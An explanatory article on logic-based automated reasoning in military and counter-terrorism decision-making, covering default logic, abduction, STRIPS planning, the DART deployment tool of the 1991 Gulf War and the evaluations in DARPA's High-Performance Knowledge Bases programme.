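# Automated reasoning for military and counter-terrorism decisions: what logic-based systems can and cannot deliver

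## What logic-based reasoning is and where it enters security decisions

Automated reasoning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a computer derives conclusions from facts and rules that people have written in a logical language. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes the two main parts of such a logic-based system: a knowledge base, which stores the facts, rules and definitions, and an inference engine, a general-purpose program that works out what follows from them. Armed forces and security services have applied such systems to transport plans, intelligence about hidden enemies, air passengers' data and the question of whether the law permits an attack. Much of the research money came from the US defence department's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has funded artificial intelligence since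 the 1960s.

If the facts and rules are true and every step is correct, the conclusion must be true. The following invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how this guarantee depends on those conditions.

### A convoy and a bridge

A supply convoy has to reach a depot by 16:00. The dispatcher's software holds these facts and rules:

- Fact 1: The convoy leaves at 12:00 and its deadline is 16:00.
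- Fact 2: Its heaviest truck weighs 28 tonnes.
- Fact 3: The bridge on the main road is open and bears trucks of up to 30 tonnes.
- Fact 4: The main road takes three hours. The detour takes six.
- Rule 1: If a bridge is open and no truck in a convoy exceeds its weight limit, the convoy can take the road over it.
- Rule 2: If a convoy can take a road, it can arrive at its departure time plus the travel time for that road.
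- Rule 3: If a convoy can arrive by its deadline, it can arrive on time.

Every line is a premise, something the system starts from. Deduction means working out what follows from the premises. Facts 2 and 3 with Rule 1 give "the convoy can take the main road". Facts 1 and 4 with Rule 2 then give an arrival at 15:00, and Rule 3 gives the answer, which is yes, with an hour to spare.

Each of those steps is a valid inference. *Types of Inferences*, from the free-textbook publisher OpenStax, defines an inference as valid if its structure guarantees a true conclusion when the premises are true. A valid inference can therefore still have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false.

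Suppose enemy sappers blew up the bridge yesterday and nobody told the dispatcher. Fact 3 is now false, but the software goes through the same valid steps and again returns 15:00. The convoy drives to the river, turns round and arrives hours late. A logician checking the proof would find no mistake in it, because the mistake is in the list of facts.

### Where "the bridge is open" comes from

Headquarters staff don't enter an update every morning confirming that each bridge is still standing, so the software has to treat the bridges as standing by default. Logicians have developed ways to state such assumptions explicitly.

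A default rule applies unless an exception is known. The dispatcher's rule would be "a bridge on the map is open unless something shows that it is not". *Non-monotonic Logic* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) describes Raymond Reiter's 1980 default logic, in which such a rule has the form (γ : θ) / τ. If γ is known and there is no evidence that θ is false, the system may infer τ. Here γ is "this is a bridge", and θ and τ are both "it is open". Once a report of the explosion comes in, the rule no longer applies and the system withdraws the 15:00 arrival. In deduction from fixed premises, by contrast, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

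Default rules can conflict. An engineer might add "bridges within range of enemy guns are usually closed", and this bridge is within range. The usual remedy is to apply the more specific rule, but sometimes neither is more specific. For example, a scout may report the bridge open while a drone analyst reports it down, when both are usually right. Under what logicians call the sceptical approach, the system draws neither conclusion. Under the credulous approach, it keeps both as possibilities so that a person can choose between them on other grounds. Logic alone does not settle which approach the software should take, so someone has to decide in advance.

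To apply the default, the software must also check that nothing shows the bridge to be closed. It usually searches a damage log and, if it finds no entry, treats "damaged" as false. This is the closed-world assumption, under which a system treats anything it cannot show to be true as false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database and tells the client that there is none. The agent can safely conclude this because airlines want their flights listed. But damage appears in a log only if someone saw it, was able to report it and got the message through, so an empty log could mean either that the bridge is intact or that a patrol could not report the damage.

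### Reasoning backwards, and reasoning with odds

Abduction is inference to a hidden cause or location that would explain an observation. Suppose the convoy has still not arrived at 17:00. A destroyed bridge could have forced it onto the six-hour detour, but a breakdown, an ambush or a wrong turn would also explain the delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the textbook rule: from evidence E and candidate explanations H₁ to Hₙ, infer that the candidate that best explains E is true.

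The rule can give a false conclusion even when its premises are true, and it ranks only the explanations that someone has thought of. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the top-ranked explanation may be merely "the best of a bad lot". If the dispatcher's knowledge base contains destroyed bridges and breakdowns but no ambushes, the software will never return an ambush, however well one would fit. This matters more in war than in, say, medicine, because an enemy with something to hide, unlike a disease, has good reason to look for explanations that are missing from the list.

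A probabilistic rule has the form "if A, then B with probability p". For example, if a bridge lies within ten kilometres of the front, then it is open on a given day with probability 0.9. A convoy that must cross one such bridge, and that nothing else can delay, arrives on time with probability 0.9. If the road has two such bridges, the chance that both are open is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, provided they open and close independently of each other. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9.

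Assumptions of this kind are hard to avoid. Grosof (2026), a DARPA programme manager, gives the arithmetic for 600 logical statements in the presentation *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering*. A full table of their joint probabilities needs 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, which is more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 clusters of ten, each independent of the others, the table can be replaced by 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 numbers. Independence is then another premise, and it is false if an enemy battery shells both bridges on the same afternoon.

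### What such systems promise

The most obvious benefit is repeatability. The same premises and procedure give the same answer each time, so an error can be reproduced, which makes it easier to find.

The rule trace records which facts and rules produced a conclusion. The convoy's trace is only a few lines long, and an officer who has just driven past the wreckage can point to Fact 3. For this reason, Senglaub and Harris (2002) wanted an explanation function in the decision aid against roadside bombs they were designing at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. In *A Modified Perspective of Decision Support in C2*, they argued that a commander who can see why the software proposes something can better combine the proposal with fresh local information.

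A trace has limits too. Čyras and colleagues note that the traces of early systems left out the system's general goals and its strategy for solving the problem, and that later work still often omits the rationale behind each step. The convoy's trace, for example, contains Rule 1 but no reason to believe it. Čyras and colleagues also reject the idea that working with symbols is enough to make a system explainable. A trace with several thousand lines can be complete and still be too long for people to read.

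Consistency checks catch premises that contradict one another. When the report of the explosion arrives, the knowledge base may hold both "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open". In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so the software could now prove both that the convoy arrives on time and that it does not. One cautious repair is to find every consistent set of premises to which no other premise can be added without causing a contradiction, then trust only the premises that belong to all of these sets. This keeps the truck's weight of 28 tonnes and removes both statements about the bridge. The check shows that something is wrong but not which report to believe. It also would not have helped before the report arrived, when the premises were false but consistent.

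Some logics offer a stronger guarantee called completeness, which means that a procedure can find every conclusion that follows from the premises. First-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties, has complete procedures, but second-order logic, which also allows general statements about properties themselves, does not. Even in first-order logic, the search for a proof may never end if no proof exists. A search of a finite road map does end, so if the software reports that "no route gets there by 16:00", it has missed no route that its premises allow. It still cannot consider a route across a ford that nobody entered in the map.

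Statistical learning starts from examples instead of written rules. Given the records of thousands of past convoys, a program would adjust its internal numbers until its predicted arrival times fitted the real ones. It might learn that convoys run late after heavy shelling without anyone having written a rule about bridges, but it could not prove that today's convoy will be on time. Grosof credits machine learning with broad applicability and fluent dialogue, and faults it for weak assurance, weak explanations and frequent errors. Grosof rates automated reasoning the opposite way, with proofs for its answers but narrow applicability and computing times that can explode as the logic grows richer. Grosof manages a DARPA programme to merge the two approaches and so has an interest in promoting it, but the comparison concedes a good deal about the limits of logic. The programme's page, *CLARA*,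 criticises the common industry practice of adding reasoning components to a language model, a statistical system trained on text, as a limited way of providing safeguards. Military software has mostly moved towards learning. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), military and other decision tools of the 1970s relied on intricate decision trees, and developers have since shifted from writing rules by hand to training on data.

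### Expert systems and the cost of writing rules

The best-known early logic-based systems were expert systems, programs that imitate specialists' decisions using if-then rules obtained from them. MYCIN, begun at Stanford in 1972, dealt with blood infections, and PROSPECTOR advised geologists on mineral deposits. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020), a history that DARPA supported, describes how the agency then invested in the technique. Its Strategic Computing Initiative, announced in 1983 with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years, was to produce a pilot's assistant, a self-driving army vehicle and a naval battle management system, all using expert systems for reasoning.

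The limits of these rules soon became clear. Two of MYCIN's developers, Bruce Buchanan and Ted Shortliffe, observed that writing every rule in the same form blurs the difference between a chance association, a cause and a definition. "Trucks over 30 tonnes cannot cross" and "bridges near the front are closed" look alike in such a program, though the first states an engineering limit and the second describes a pattern in the war so far. Early methods of scoring confidence in rules, such as MYCIN's scale from –1 to 1, gave poor and odd results in important situations, and researchers eventually settled on networks based on probability theory.

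The cost of getting knowledge into the machine has been harder to reduce. In a 2024 DARPA article, Grosof said that translating people's knowledge of obligations and permissions into logic was still "very expensive and slow", because engineers trained in logic have to sit down with experts in the subject. The same problem held back the large military knowledge bases that DARPA funded around 2000.

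### Three uses

Security organisations ask these systems three kinds of question: whether a plan will work or the system can produce one, what the enemy is hiding or about to do, and whether the rules permit an action.

The convoy is an example of the first kind. A fuller example is CADET, a planning tool for US Army ground operations. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) gives a first-hand account of it. Staff entered a commander's course of action, or outline of a candidate plan, as about 2 to 20 high-level tasks. CADET expanded these into as many as 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Its knowledge base also held rules for enemy reactions. For instance, when one unit passed through another's lines, the software checked for enemy artillery within range, assumed it would fire, and planned a response.

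The developers ran a blind test over five scenarios. Nine field-grade officers graded plans on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant typical quality at the time, without knowing whether army staff or CADET had produced them. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staff's 4.4, a statistically insignificant difference. CADET's plans took about 0.4 person-hours of work, against 16 for the staff's. But the judges graded the plans only on paper, so the test did not show whether they would have worked against a real opponent. Kott and Ownby acknowledge that CADET's apparent foresight was "largely an illusion", since it planned backwards from key events that the commander had already chosen, and that it did not reason about deception at all.

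Inferring what an enemy hides or intends is harder, partly because the premises are harder to write. *Micro-PSYPRE* (Bringsjord, Clark and colleagues, 2007) describes a small prototype built for the US Air Force around a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs. A planner could ask what one player in a conflict would do if another took a given action, and get an answer supported by a deductive argument. The team built the prototype around wargames about Nicaragua and Iraq, so its premises came from a rulebook. They named vagueness as the main obstacle to building a larger system. Physics can predict the blast of a cruise missile, but no comparable theory predicts its effect on morale. It is harder to express "the villagers are losing heart" in logic than "the bridge bears 30 tonnes", and a proof that depends on the villagers' morale is no more reliable than someone's guess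 about it.

The third question, whether an act is permitted, calls for deontic logic, which has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. DARPA has a programme to turn English text about obligations, permissions and prohibitions into logic, and names rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how forces may use force, as one application. Grosof offers a sample constraint: do not target something if it is too close to a school bus. Someone has to set the distance that counts as "too close" and decide what the software should do when it has no record of a bus. Under the closed-world assumption, the software will infer from the missing record that there is no bus.

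### Advice and action

In the convoy example, the software is a decision support system because a dispatcher reads its answer and gives the order. Such systems inform or recommend a decision that a person formally takes. A study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), divides their functions into describing a situation, predicting what comes next and recommending an action.

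The most cited definition of an autonomous weapon system, which *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes from a US defence department directive, requires that the system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that, read literally, definitions of this sort can include a human soldier. The category also doesn't require artificial intelligence, since some classifications include landmines, as Blanchard and Bruun mention.

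An autonomous weapon acting on a false premise, such as a misidentified target, can strike at once, whereas a decision support system with the same false premise causes harm only when a person acts on its output. That person has a chance to notice the error, depending on how much time they have and what else they can see. A dispatcher with one convoy can telephone the engineers about the bridge, but a dispatcher with two hundred convoys and a minute for each will mostly accept what the system recommends. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that people may come to rely on the machine so heavily that they passively approve its recommendations.

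## DART: checking deployment plans in the 1991 Gulf War

In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the United States began moving an army to Saudi Arabia. US Transportation Command organised the ships and aircraft, and DARPA's contractors were installing new planning software there that same month. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, checked whether a deployment plan written by people would work with the available ships, aircraft and ports. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* describes it as the first major operational military deployment of AI, and credits it with cutting the time for a check from four days to hours.

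DART was clearly useful, but it is much less certain that automated reasoning made it useful, or that DART repaid the cost of decades of AI research, as its admirers have claimed.

### Why the check took days

A real deployment has thousands of movements, whereas the invented convoy had one route to check and one deadline. Military staff record these movements in a database called time-phased force and deployment data. Each record covers a unit or a load of supplies, the places it passes through and the dates it should be there. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) puts a medium-sized plan at about 7,000 records and a large one at 40,000.

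Planners have to check the records together, because the movements listed in them need the same ships and docks. Suppose a port can unload two ships a day and the plan has six arriving on Monday. Each ship is on time, but the last two will not be unloaded until Wednesday. If one of them carries a tank battalion due on Tuesday, the plan fails, although no single record in it is wrong. Planners find such failures by running a simulation that assigns every movement to a ship or aircraft and calculates when it would arrive.

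Simulations of this kind existed before DART, and the delay came mostly from the work around them. Planners using the earlier system, which Hedberg (2002) describes as a black box, could not inspect or adjust the schedules interactively. Berliner and colleagues report that days often passed between running a simulation and being able to change the plan in response. Since a first draft seldom works, planners had to repeat this process several times. Creating or modifying a plan's data often took longer than the crisis it was meant to address.

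### What DART did with a plan

A planner using DART first copied a plan from the military's central planning system to a workstation. The software could select any group of records, such as all the cargo passing through one port, and change them with one command. It also had ready-made searches for common inconsistencies, such as a unit scheduled to sail before it reached the port.

Next the planner specified how many ships and aircraft of each type were available, which ports they could use, and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open. DART passed all this to a simulation model, usually RAPIDSIM, and displayed the simulated deliveries as graphs and tables. If the tank battalion arrived a day late in the simulation, the planner could add a ship, choose another port or move a date, and run the model again. The finished plan went back to the central system in its original format.

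*The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), a final report by BBN, one of the companies that built DART, dates the software's first installation to 13–17 August 1990. DARPA had meant it as a quick demonstration but soon redirected the project to support the deployment to the Gulf. After an autumn of intense development, planners at Transportation Command and US European Command used it during the winter of 1990–91, though according to BBN only for portions of the operation.

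Accounts differ on how much time DART saved. BBN credits it with cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one, a much smaller saving than "four days to hours". Berliner and colleagues claim a drop from days to minutes, but only for a single round of simulating and changing a plan. These figures probably cover different parts of the work. None is accompanied by an explanation of how it was measured, and most come from people who built or paid for the software. The accounts agree that planners could try more alternatives in the same time. The figures compare DART with the procedures of 1990, so they don't show how quickly US transport planners work in 2026 or what tools they use.

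### How much of this was reasoning

Very little of DART was reasoning in the sense of a program searching for a proof or a plan. Berliner and colleagues list five main benefits: modern workstations, an architecture that could incorporate other programs, a graphical interface, a set of planning functions that worked together, and a relational database, which stores records in linked tables. The developers wrote that existing systems already performed every major function DART supported, and that the main deficiency was that military planners lacked tools businesses and universities already had.

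DART did some inference, since simulating a deployment means deriving arrival dates from explicit premises about cargo, ships and ports, and searching for inconsistent records is a simple form of consistency checking. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* also credits DART with "intelligent, expert analysis routines". But the part closest to AI research, a component that would generate a detailed plan from a list of major forces, had not been integrated by December 1992, almost two years after the war. DART's success is therefore good evidence for giving planners fast access to their own data, but only weak evidence for automated planning.

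### Plans from preconditions and effects

In automated planning, the program itself finds a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. The classic method is STRIPS, which Richard Fikes (a co-author of the DARPA history) and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. They developed it for Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS describes the world as a set of logical statements. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which make some statements true and others false.

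Take an invented tank company that has to get from its barracks to a port in the Gulf. At the start, the company is in barracks and an empty ship is at the home port. The planner has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Company in barracks | Company at home port | Company in barracks |
| Load | Company and ship both at home port | Company aboard ship | Company at home port |
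| Sail | Ship at home port | Ship at Gulf port | Ship at home port |
| Unload | Company aboard, ship at Gulf port | Company at Gulf port | Company aboard ship |

A planner can find the plan by working backwards. Only Unload puts the company at the Gulf port, and it requires the company to be aboard and the ship to be at that port. Load puts the company aboard, and Sail moves the ship to the Gulf port. Load requires both the company and the ship to be at the home port. Rail brings the company there. The ship starts there but leaves with Sail, so Load must come before Sail. The plan is therefore Rail, Load, Sail, Unload, which is the only one of the 24 possible orders of these four actions that works.

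This inference is valid, but its premises are very restricted. Classic STRIPS assumes that the planner can observe everything, that every action succeeds and that nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. It does not represent costs or limited resources. In STRIPS, the tank company's plan is correct even if another company needs the same ship, or if the crossing takes three weeks and the deadline is in two. DART's users needed to check for exactly these problems.

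Hierarchical task networks, which Earl Sacerdoti first described in 1973, add expert knowledge of how to do a job. The planner starts with a large task and splits it up using written templates, instead of searching through single actions. One template might divide "deploy a company overseas" into "bring it to a port" and "ship it across". A second divides "ship it across" into Load, Sail and Unload. With Rail for the first half, the result is the same four steps, and the program doesn't have to consider the other 23 orders. But the planner will never propose an airlift unless it has a template for one.

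Groups with real planning problems have mostly preferred this approach. NASA used one such planner, CASPER, in spacecraft and rover projects, and general-purpose ones such as O-Plan, SIPE-2 and SHOP2 had various applications.

SIPE-2 was also the basis of SOCAP, a program meant to supply what DART lacked. SOCAP helped a planner choose a type of mission, matched forces to specific enemy threats, and then added the movements needed to get those forces into place. A second program filled in the supporting units and their supplies, and DART checked whether the transport would work. Bienkowski (1996), in *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development*, reports demonstrations at US Central Command and the Pentagon in early 1992, using knowledge from a staff-college exercise. Bienkowski writes that the demonstrations showed the approach was feasible, but not that it was operationally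 effective. SIPE-2 also had no facility for reasoning about time, a serious gap in software for planning deployments, so the team had to add one from General Electric.

Some critics doubted the whole idea, arguing that officers do not plan by breaking abstract tasks into smaller and smaller ones, and that SIPE-2's language cannot capture principles such as economy of force. Bienkowski replied that the critics had overlooked the most promising uses, which were preparing complicated input for a simulation, exploring what-if questions and doing the tedious detailed planning. This defence is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because it presents the automated planner as an assistant to someone who already knows roughly what the plan should be.

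### Did DART repay 30 years of AI funding?

The most famous claim about DART is that the money it saved in the Gulf repaid 30 years of government spending on AI. Hedberg attributes it to Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war. The US Department of Commerce gave the claim official standing in August 1994, when the summary of its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* stated that DART alone "reportedly more than offset" everything DARPA had put into AI research in the previous 30 years.

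The word "reportedly" matters because the summary gives no figure for the savings and no calculation. Its spending figures do suggest how large the savings would have to be. The Defense Department spent about $125 million a year on AI research between 1989 and 1994, or $750 million over those six years. Not all of that was DARPA's, but the claim also covers another 24 years. Planners' working hours could hardly account for savings on this scale. The savings would have to come from avoiding unnecessary ships and flights, and estimating them would require working out what the deployment would have cost without DART.

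The claim also grew as people repeated it. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites the Commerce Department for the statement that DART paid back all US government investment in AI over 30 years. The department had written only about DARPA's investment, and had qualified the claim with "reportedly", which Tate omits. Tate was introducing a volume of research from the planning programme that produced DART. That programme had a budget of some $66 million over its three phases. A claim that DART repaid this amount would be easier to believe, but Tate gives no figures to support it either.

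Reis could have repeated the story in DARPA (2007), an interview about the director's job that dwells on the agency's part in the Gulf War. Reis talked about a simulated tank battle and an infrared beacon, designed and produced in ten days, to stop US aircraft from firing on their own side's vehicles, but did not mention DART. The omission does not disprove the claim, since Reis may have forgotten after 16 years, but if DART had paid for everything else, one might expect a director to remember it.

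Even if the saving were proven, it would be unclear what to credit for it. If most of the benefit came from workstations, databases and a better screen, it is odd to count it as a return on AI research. The Commerce Department might have disagreed, since in its assessment it also traced windows and spreadsheets to AI laboratories. By that reasoning, almost any modern software would count towards that return. Without a published calculation, the claim is best treated as hearsay from an agency with an interest in it.

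### What reached users afterwards

DARPA continued to fund planning software, and *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* records which projects the military adopted. One was SOFTools, a tool for small special-operations units that came out of a programme begun in 1996. It gave planners templates with slots for the place, time, people and equipment, and constraints on how to fill them. Users could lay out a mission on a timeline, merge it with other teams' plans and remove conflicts. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* reports that studies found such tools cut planning time by a factor of four, but it does not identify the studies. SOFTools stayed in active use for several years and became the basis for later mission-planning tools.

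The Barrel Allocator, the Air Force's tool for assigning aircraft and crews to airlift missions, also went into service. The missions usually needed more aircraft and crews than the Air Force had, so a purely automatic scheduler would have had to leave some missions out. With the Barrel Allocator, a planner could relax a constraint they knew was not critical and see the resulting schedule.

Two more ambitious programmes fared worse. The JFACC programme started in 1996 and was named after the joint forces air component commander, who runs the air campaign in a major war. It aimed to cut the time needed to respond to a new mission requirement from days to hours or minutes. Demonstrations suggested that this was feasible, but the Air Force did not adopt most of the results because modifying or replacing parts of its existing systems would have been costly and risky. The main exceptions were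 improved versions of the Barrel Allocator and of an earlier tool that guided people through writing air campaign plans.

JAGUAR, begun in 2003, was another attempt, meant to learn from watching planners at work, break their plans into fragments and reassemble these into plans for new situations. It too did not enter operational use as a programme, because it did not match the systems then in use, but later Air Force programmes adapted its way of representing plans.

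Neither programme seems to have failed because of faulty reasoning. DART had the advantage of reading the military's existing files and returning them in the same format, so planners could adopt it without rebuilding the central system.

### Why transport planning suits logic

Transport planning is among the military tasks best suited to logic-based systems. Planners can get most of the data from their own side, such as what a battalion weighs or how many ships a port can unload, and most of the constraints are explicit numbers. Most importantly, the software checks the plan before anyone acts on it. If it has the wrong weight for a tank, a planner can correct the figure and run the simulation again, and a mistake caught before the order goes out wastes only time. Responsibility is also clear, because people write the plan, choose the assumptions and decide whether to use the result.

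Owning the data does not guarantee that it is right or up to date, however. DART's developers expected that once planners could easily see their data, they would want it to be more accurate and consistent. Government Executive's *Logistics Lessons* (2003) reports that a dozen years later, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, updates to the military's transport tracking network were taking hours instead of the usual minutes. Aircraft landed in the Gulf before the system had recorded their take-off. The volume of data had overwhelmed the servers, and replacing them would have taken nine months, so the team bought a few new and refurbished machines to get through the war. A planner relying on that network would have been reasoning from premises that were three hours old. An aircraft can complete its whole flight in that time, though the delay hardly matters for a ship in mid-ocean.

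These errors concerned the military's own ships and aircraft, so many of them could be corrected with a telephone call. DARPA also funded software for critiquing battle plans, but that software needs premises about the enemy, which can't be checked by asking the enemy.

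## DARPA's knowledge bases: answering crisis questions and criticising battle plans

Software that weighs an enemy's options needs thousands of premises that no transport database holds, about what a government wants, what its forces can do and how other countries will react. In 1997 DARPA set out to learn how quickly people could write such premises down. Its High-Performance Knowledge Bases programme ran until 1999, had a budget of $34 million and employed more than 15 companies and universities. The goal was for developers to build a knowledge base of 100,000 to a million axioms within months, and to reuse it for other tasks later. ("Axiom" is the field's word for a single fact or rule written in logic.)

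The knowledge bases were planned to be this large because earlier expert systems had been so narrow. A program that schedules heavy-lift helicopters, for instance, can't help evacuate civilians if it has no rules about evacuations. One remedy was to give programs a shared stock of common sense. Doug Lenat and colleagues had already spent 13 years writing a large one by hand, the general-purpose knowledge base Cyc. It held slightly under a million axioms about some 50,000 concepts. Fewer than 2 per cent of the axioms were almanac-style facts. Most were things people seldom need to say, such as that nobody can be in two places at once, or that you have to be where a tool is to use it.

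Two teams competed. Teknowledge, a software company, worked inside Cyc with Cyc's makers, and they added about 8,000 concepts and 80,000 statements for the first year's crisis test alone. SAIC, a defence contractor, connected separate reasoning programs and specialised knowledge bases from several universities and from SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute. SAIC's team took little from Cyc except the "upper ontology", a vocabulary of about 3,000 general terms such as "action" and "agent", and had to write most of its own rules.

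### From an English question to a sourced answer

The crisis test used an invented scenario in which fighting between Saudi Arabia and Iran leads to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The systems had to answer questions that an intelligence analyst might ask about the scenario. *Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000), SRI's final report on its share of the work, gives the example of asking what risks Iran can expect in sponsoring a terrorist attack in Saudi Arabia.

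The question fits a template with blanks for a country, an action and the word "risks" or "rewards". The teams knew the templates in advance, but the testers could fill the blanks in billions of ways, so nobody could simply store the answers. A developer or a translation program then turns the English into a logical query. Here the query asks for every event that counts as a risk to Iran of such an attack. "Risk" needs a definition, which SRI supplied as a rule:

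may-cause(A, B) and performed-by(A, C) and maleficiary(B, C) → risk-of-action(A, C, B)

In words, if action A may cause event B, country C carries out A, and B harms C, then B is a risk that C runs by doing A. ("Maleficiary" is the opposite of "beneficiary".) The theorem prover therefore has to find something harmful that an attack may cause. Under another of SRI's rules, an agent that performs a terrorist attack may cause a punishment that harms that agent. With Iran as C, all three conditions hold, and the punishment is a risk. The software returns this answer with the English wording of the rules it used and their source document, the proceedings of a ministerial conference on terrorism in Paris. Chaudhri and colleagues give a more specific sample answer, which is that sponsoring terrorism violates international norms and so may lead to sanctions against Iran.

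Every step is valid, but the premises are broader than the documents behind them. The Paris ministers had asked governments to make terrorists' acts serious crimes with correspondingly severe sentences. That request concerns the prosecution of individuals, whereas SRI's rule covers any agent, including a state. The rule also applies to whoever carries out an attack, but the question was about a sponsor. A second rule cites a White House fact sheet that called counter-terrorism a top priority of the Clinton administration. In SRI's logical version, every terrorist attack causes the United States to act against the attacker.

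The same thing happened with a question about whether Iraq had launched ballistic missiles since the 1991 Gulf War. The answer relied on a ban on Iraq possessing them, but Iraq may have had missiles despite the ban.

Small slips matter too. In one place, Chaudhri and colleagues define risk using "beneficiary" where a later version has "maleficiary". This may be only a misprint, but in a running system it would have made the software list Iran's gains as its risks.

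### The test of June 1998

The testers gave both systems seven batches of about 110 questions, and experts graded more than 1,500 answers by hand. The schedule tested whether developers could repair a system within days, and whether the repairs also helped with questions the developers had not seen.

| Batch | Content | Perfectly correct answers, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Questions known for months | Teknowledge nearly 80%, SAIC nearly 70% |
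| A | New questions | About 60% for both |
| A repeated | Same questions, after four days of repairs | About 70% for both |
| B | New questions similar to A | About 60% for both |
| C | New questions, after a change to the crisis | Teknowledge about 10 points ahead |
| C repeated | Same questions, after four days of repairs | Teknowledge about 10 points ahead |
| D | New questions similar to C | Teknowledge about 10 points ahead |

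Graders gave each answer 0 to 3 points on each of four criteria: correctness, the explanation, the sources cited and the logical representation of the question. For correctness, an answer earned 3 if it was correct and covered most of the required elements, and 2 if it was partly correct. A wrong answer could still earn 1. Total scores rose at each retest and stayed about as high on similar new questions, so the repairs also worked for questions other than the ones they were made for. Teknowledge attempted more questions than SAIC in every batch.

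The percentages in the table overstate how well both systems did, because they cover only attempted questions and measure only correctness. An analyst might well reject a correct answer that had a poor explanation or no source. When the evaluators took each question's lowest score on the four criteria, neither system did well, though Teknowledge got a 2 or 3 about twice as often as SAIC. In one batch, about 70 per cent of the questions got full marks for correctness, but only about 20 per cent got full marks on all four criteria.

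Even a perfect score meant only that experts agreed with the answer. The companies that devised the test also wrote the answer key and graded the responses. Because the crisis was fictional, no later event could show whether Iran would have faced sanctions.

In the second year, SRI's results for each type of question rest on five questions at most, so the graders' objections were more informative than the marks. Asked which interests typically lead a country to impose sanctions on an ally, SRI's system listed the interests behind sanctions in general and ignored the word "ally". The system also had a rule that if an action damages a country's interest, anything that promotes the same interest is a viable response. US sanctions would hurt China's economy and a trade agreement would help it, so under this rule China could respond to the sanctions by proposing a trade deal to the United States.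 The graders rejected this. Among the answers to such questions, those that earned any marks averaged 50 per cent.

SRI also struggled to define when two interests "agree". It first treated them as agreeing if the same kind of action furthered both, but sanctions, for example, can serve conflicting goals. It then treated them as agreeing if they belonged to the same branch of its hierarchy of concepts. The graders preferred the results, but Chaudhri and colleagues admit that the new rule was as flawed as the old one.

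### Finding convoys and guessing at command posts

In another test in 1998, the software had to use abduction to infer from traffic what an enemy was hiding. The testers simulated a division of 194 units preparing to defend an area of about 10,000 square kilometres over four days. The software received nearly 1.8 million reports on the movements of 1,848 military and 7,666 civilian vehicles. It had to find the convoys and military sites, then identify each site as a command post, artillery position, supply area or something else.

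The data were much cleaner than those from a real radar. Hills hid no vehicles, every recorded position was exact, and each vehicle had a unique number. Three research groups found 465 (64 per cent), 507 (70 per cent) and 616 (85 per cent) of the 726 convoys. The University of Massachusetts group, which found the most, simply looked for vehicles travelling at fixed distances from one another.

Sites were harder, and although the systems detected between 40 and just over 60 per cent of them, mostly by noticing where vehicles stopped, they got the type right or nearly right for only 10 to 15 per cent. The second figure is slightly unfair because it includes types that some groups never tried to identify. When the evaluators counted only the three types that the Massachusetts group had looked for, its rate was still just 20 to 39 per cent.

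The rules looked sensible. One from Stanford classified a site as probably a main supply base if it lay in the division's support area, had heavy and balanced traffic, persisted over time and sent out no major deployments. But vehicles stop at command posts as well as at depots, so a stop alone is weak evidence of a site's type. SRI tried several statistical methods instead of written rules, but had fewer than 40 sites to learn from, and accuracy stayed a little above 30 per cent. Both SRI and the Massachusetts group looked for links between movements and site types and found only weak ones.

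The evaluators thought the simulator probably caused the poor results. In a real army, a depot's traffic depends on which units need fuel and when they need it. The simulated movements were too random to contain many such patterns, so there was little for hand-written or learned rules to detect. Human analysts would probably also use intercepted communications and reports from people on the ground. The testers supplied simulated versions of these, but no team reported finding them useful. No human analyst attempted the same problem, so it is unclear whether the systems did badly by human standards.

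A third test, about damaged roads, went better. The software had to predict how soon an enemy could get traffic moving again after an air strike on a bridge or tunnel, so that planners could choose targets worth hitting. Under one of the rules, an armoured vehicle that carries a light bridge can span a gap less than 17.37 metres wide if the banks slope by less than 13.5 degrees and the vehicle is at the site (Kingston, 2001, *High Performance Knowledge Bases*). The evaluators judged two of the four systems, from George Mason University and the University of Southern California, to be working at an expert level.

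The developers could look up limits like these in American army manuals. Because the programme was unclassified, they used US equipment and doctrine to describe the enemy's engineers, so the expert-level answers apply to an enemy that repairs bridges the way the US Army does.

### Criticising a battle plan

In the programme's second year, DARPA added the task of criticising courses of action for friendly ground forces. Army staff usually draft several courses of action and compare them before the commander chooses one. The software received a sketch of each plan, a description in restricted English, and results of earlier analysis, such as the enemy's possible plans. Several teams built programs for this, each handling part of the task.

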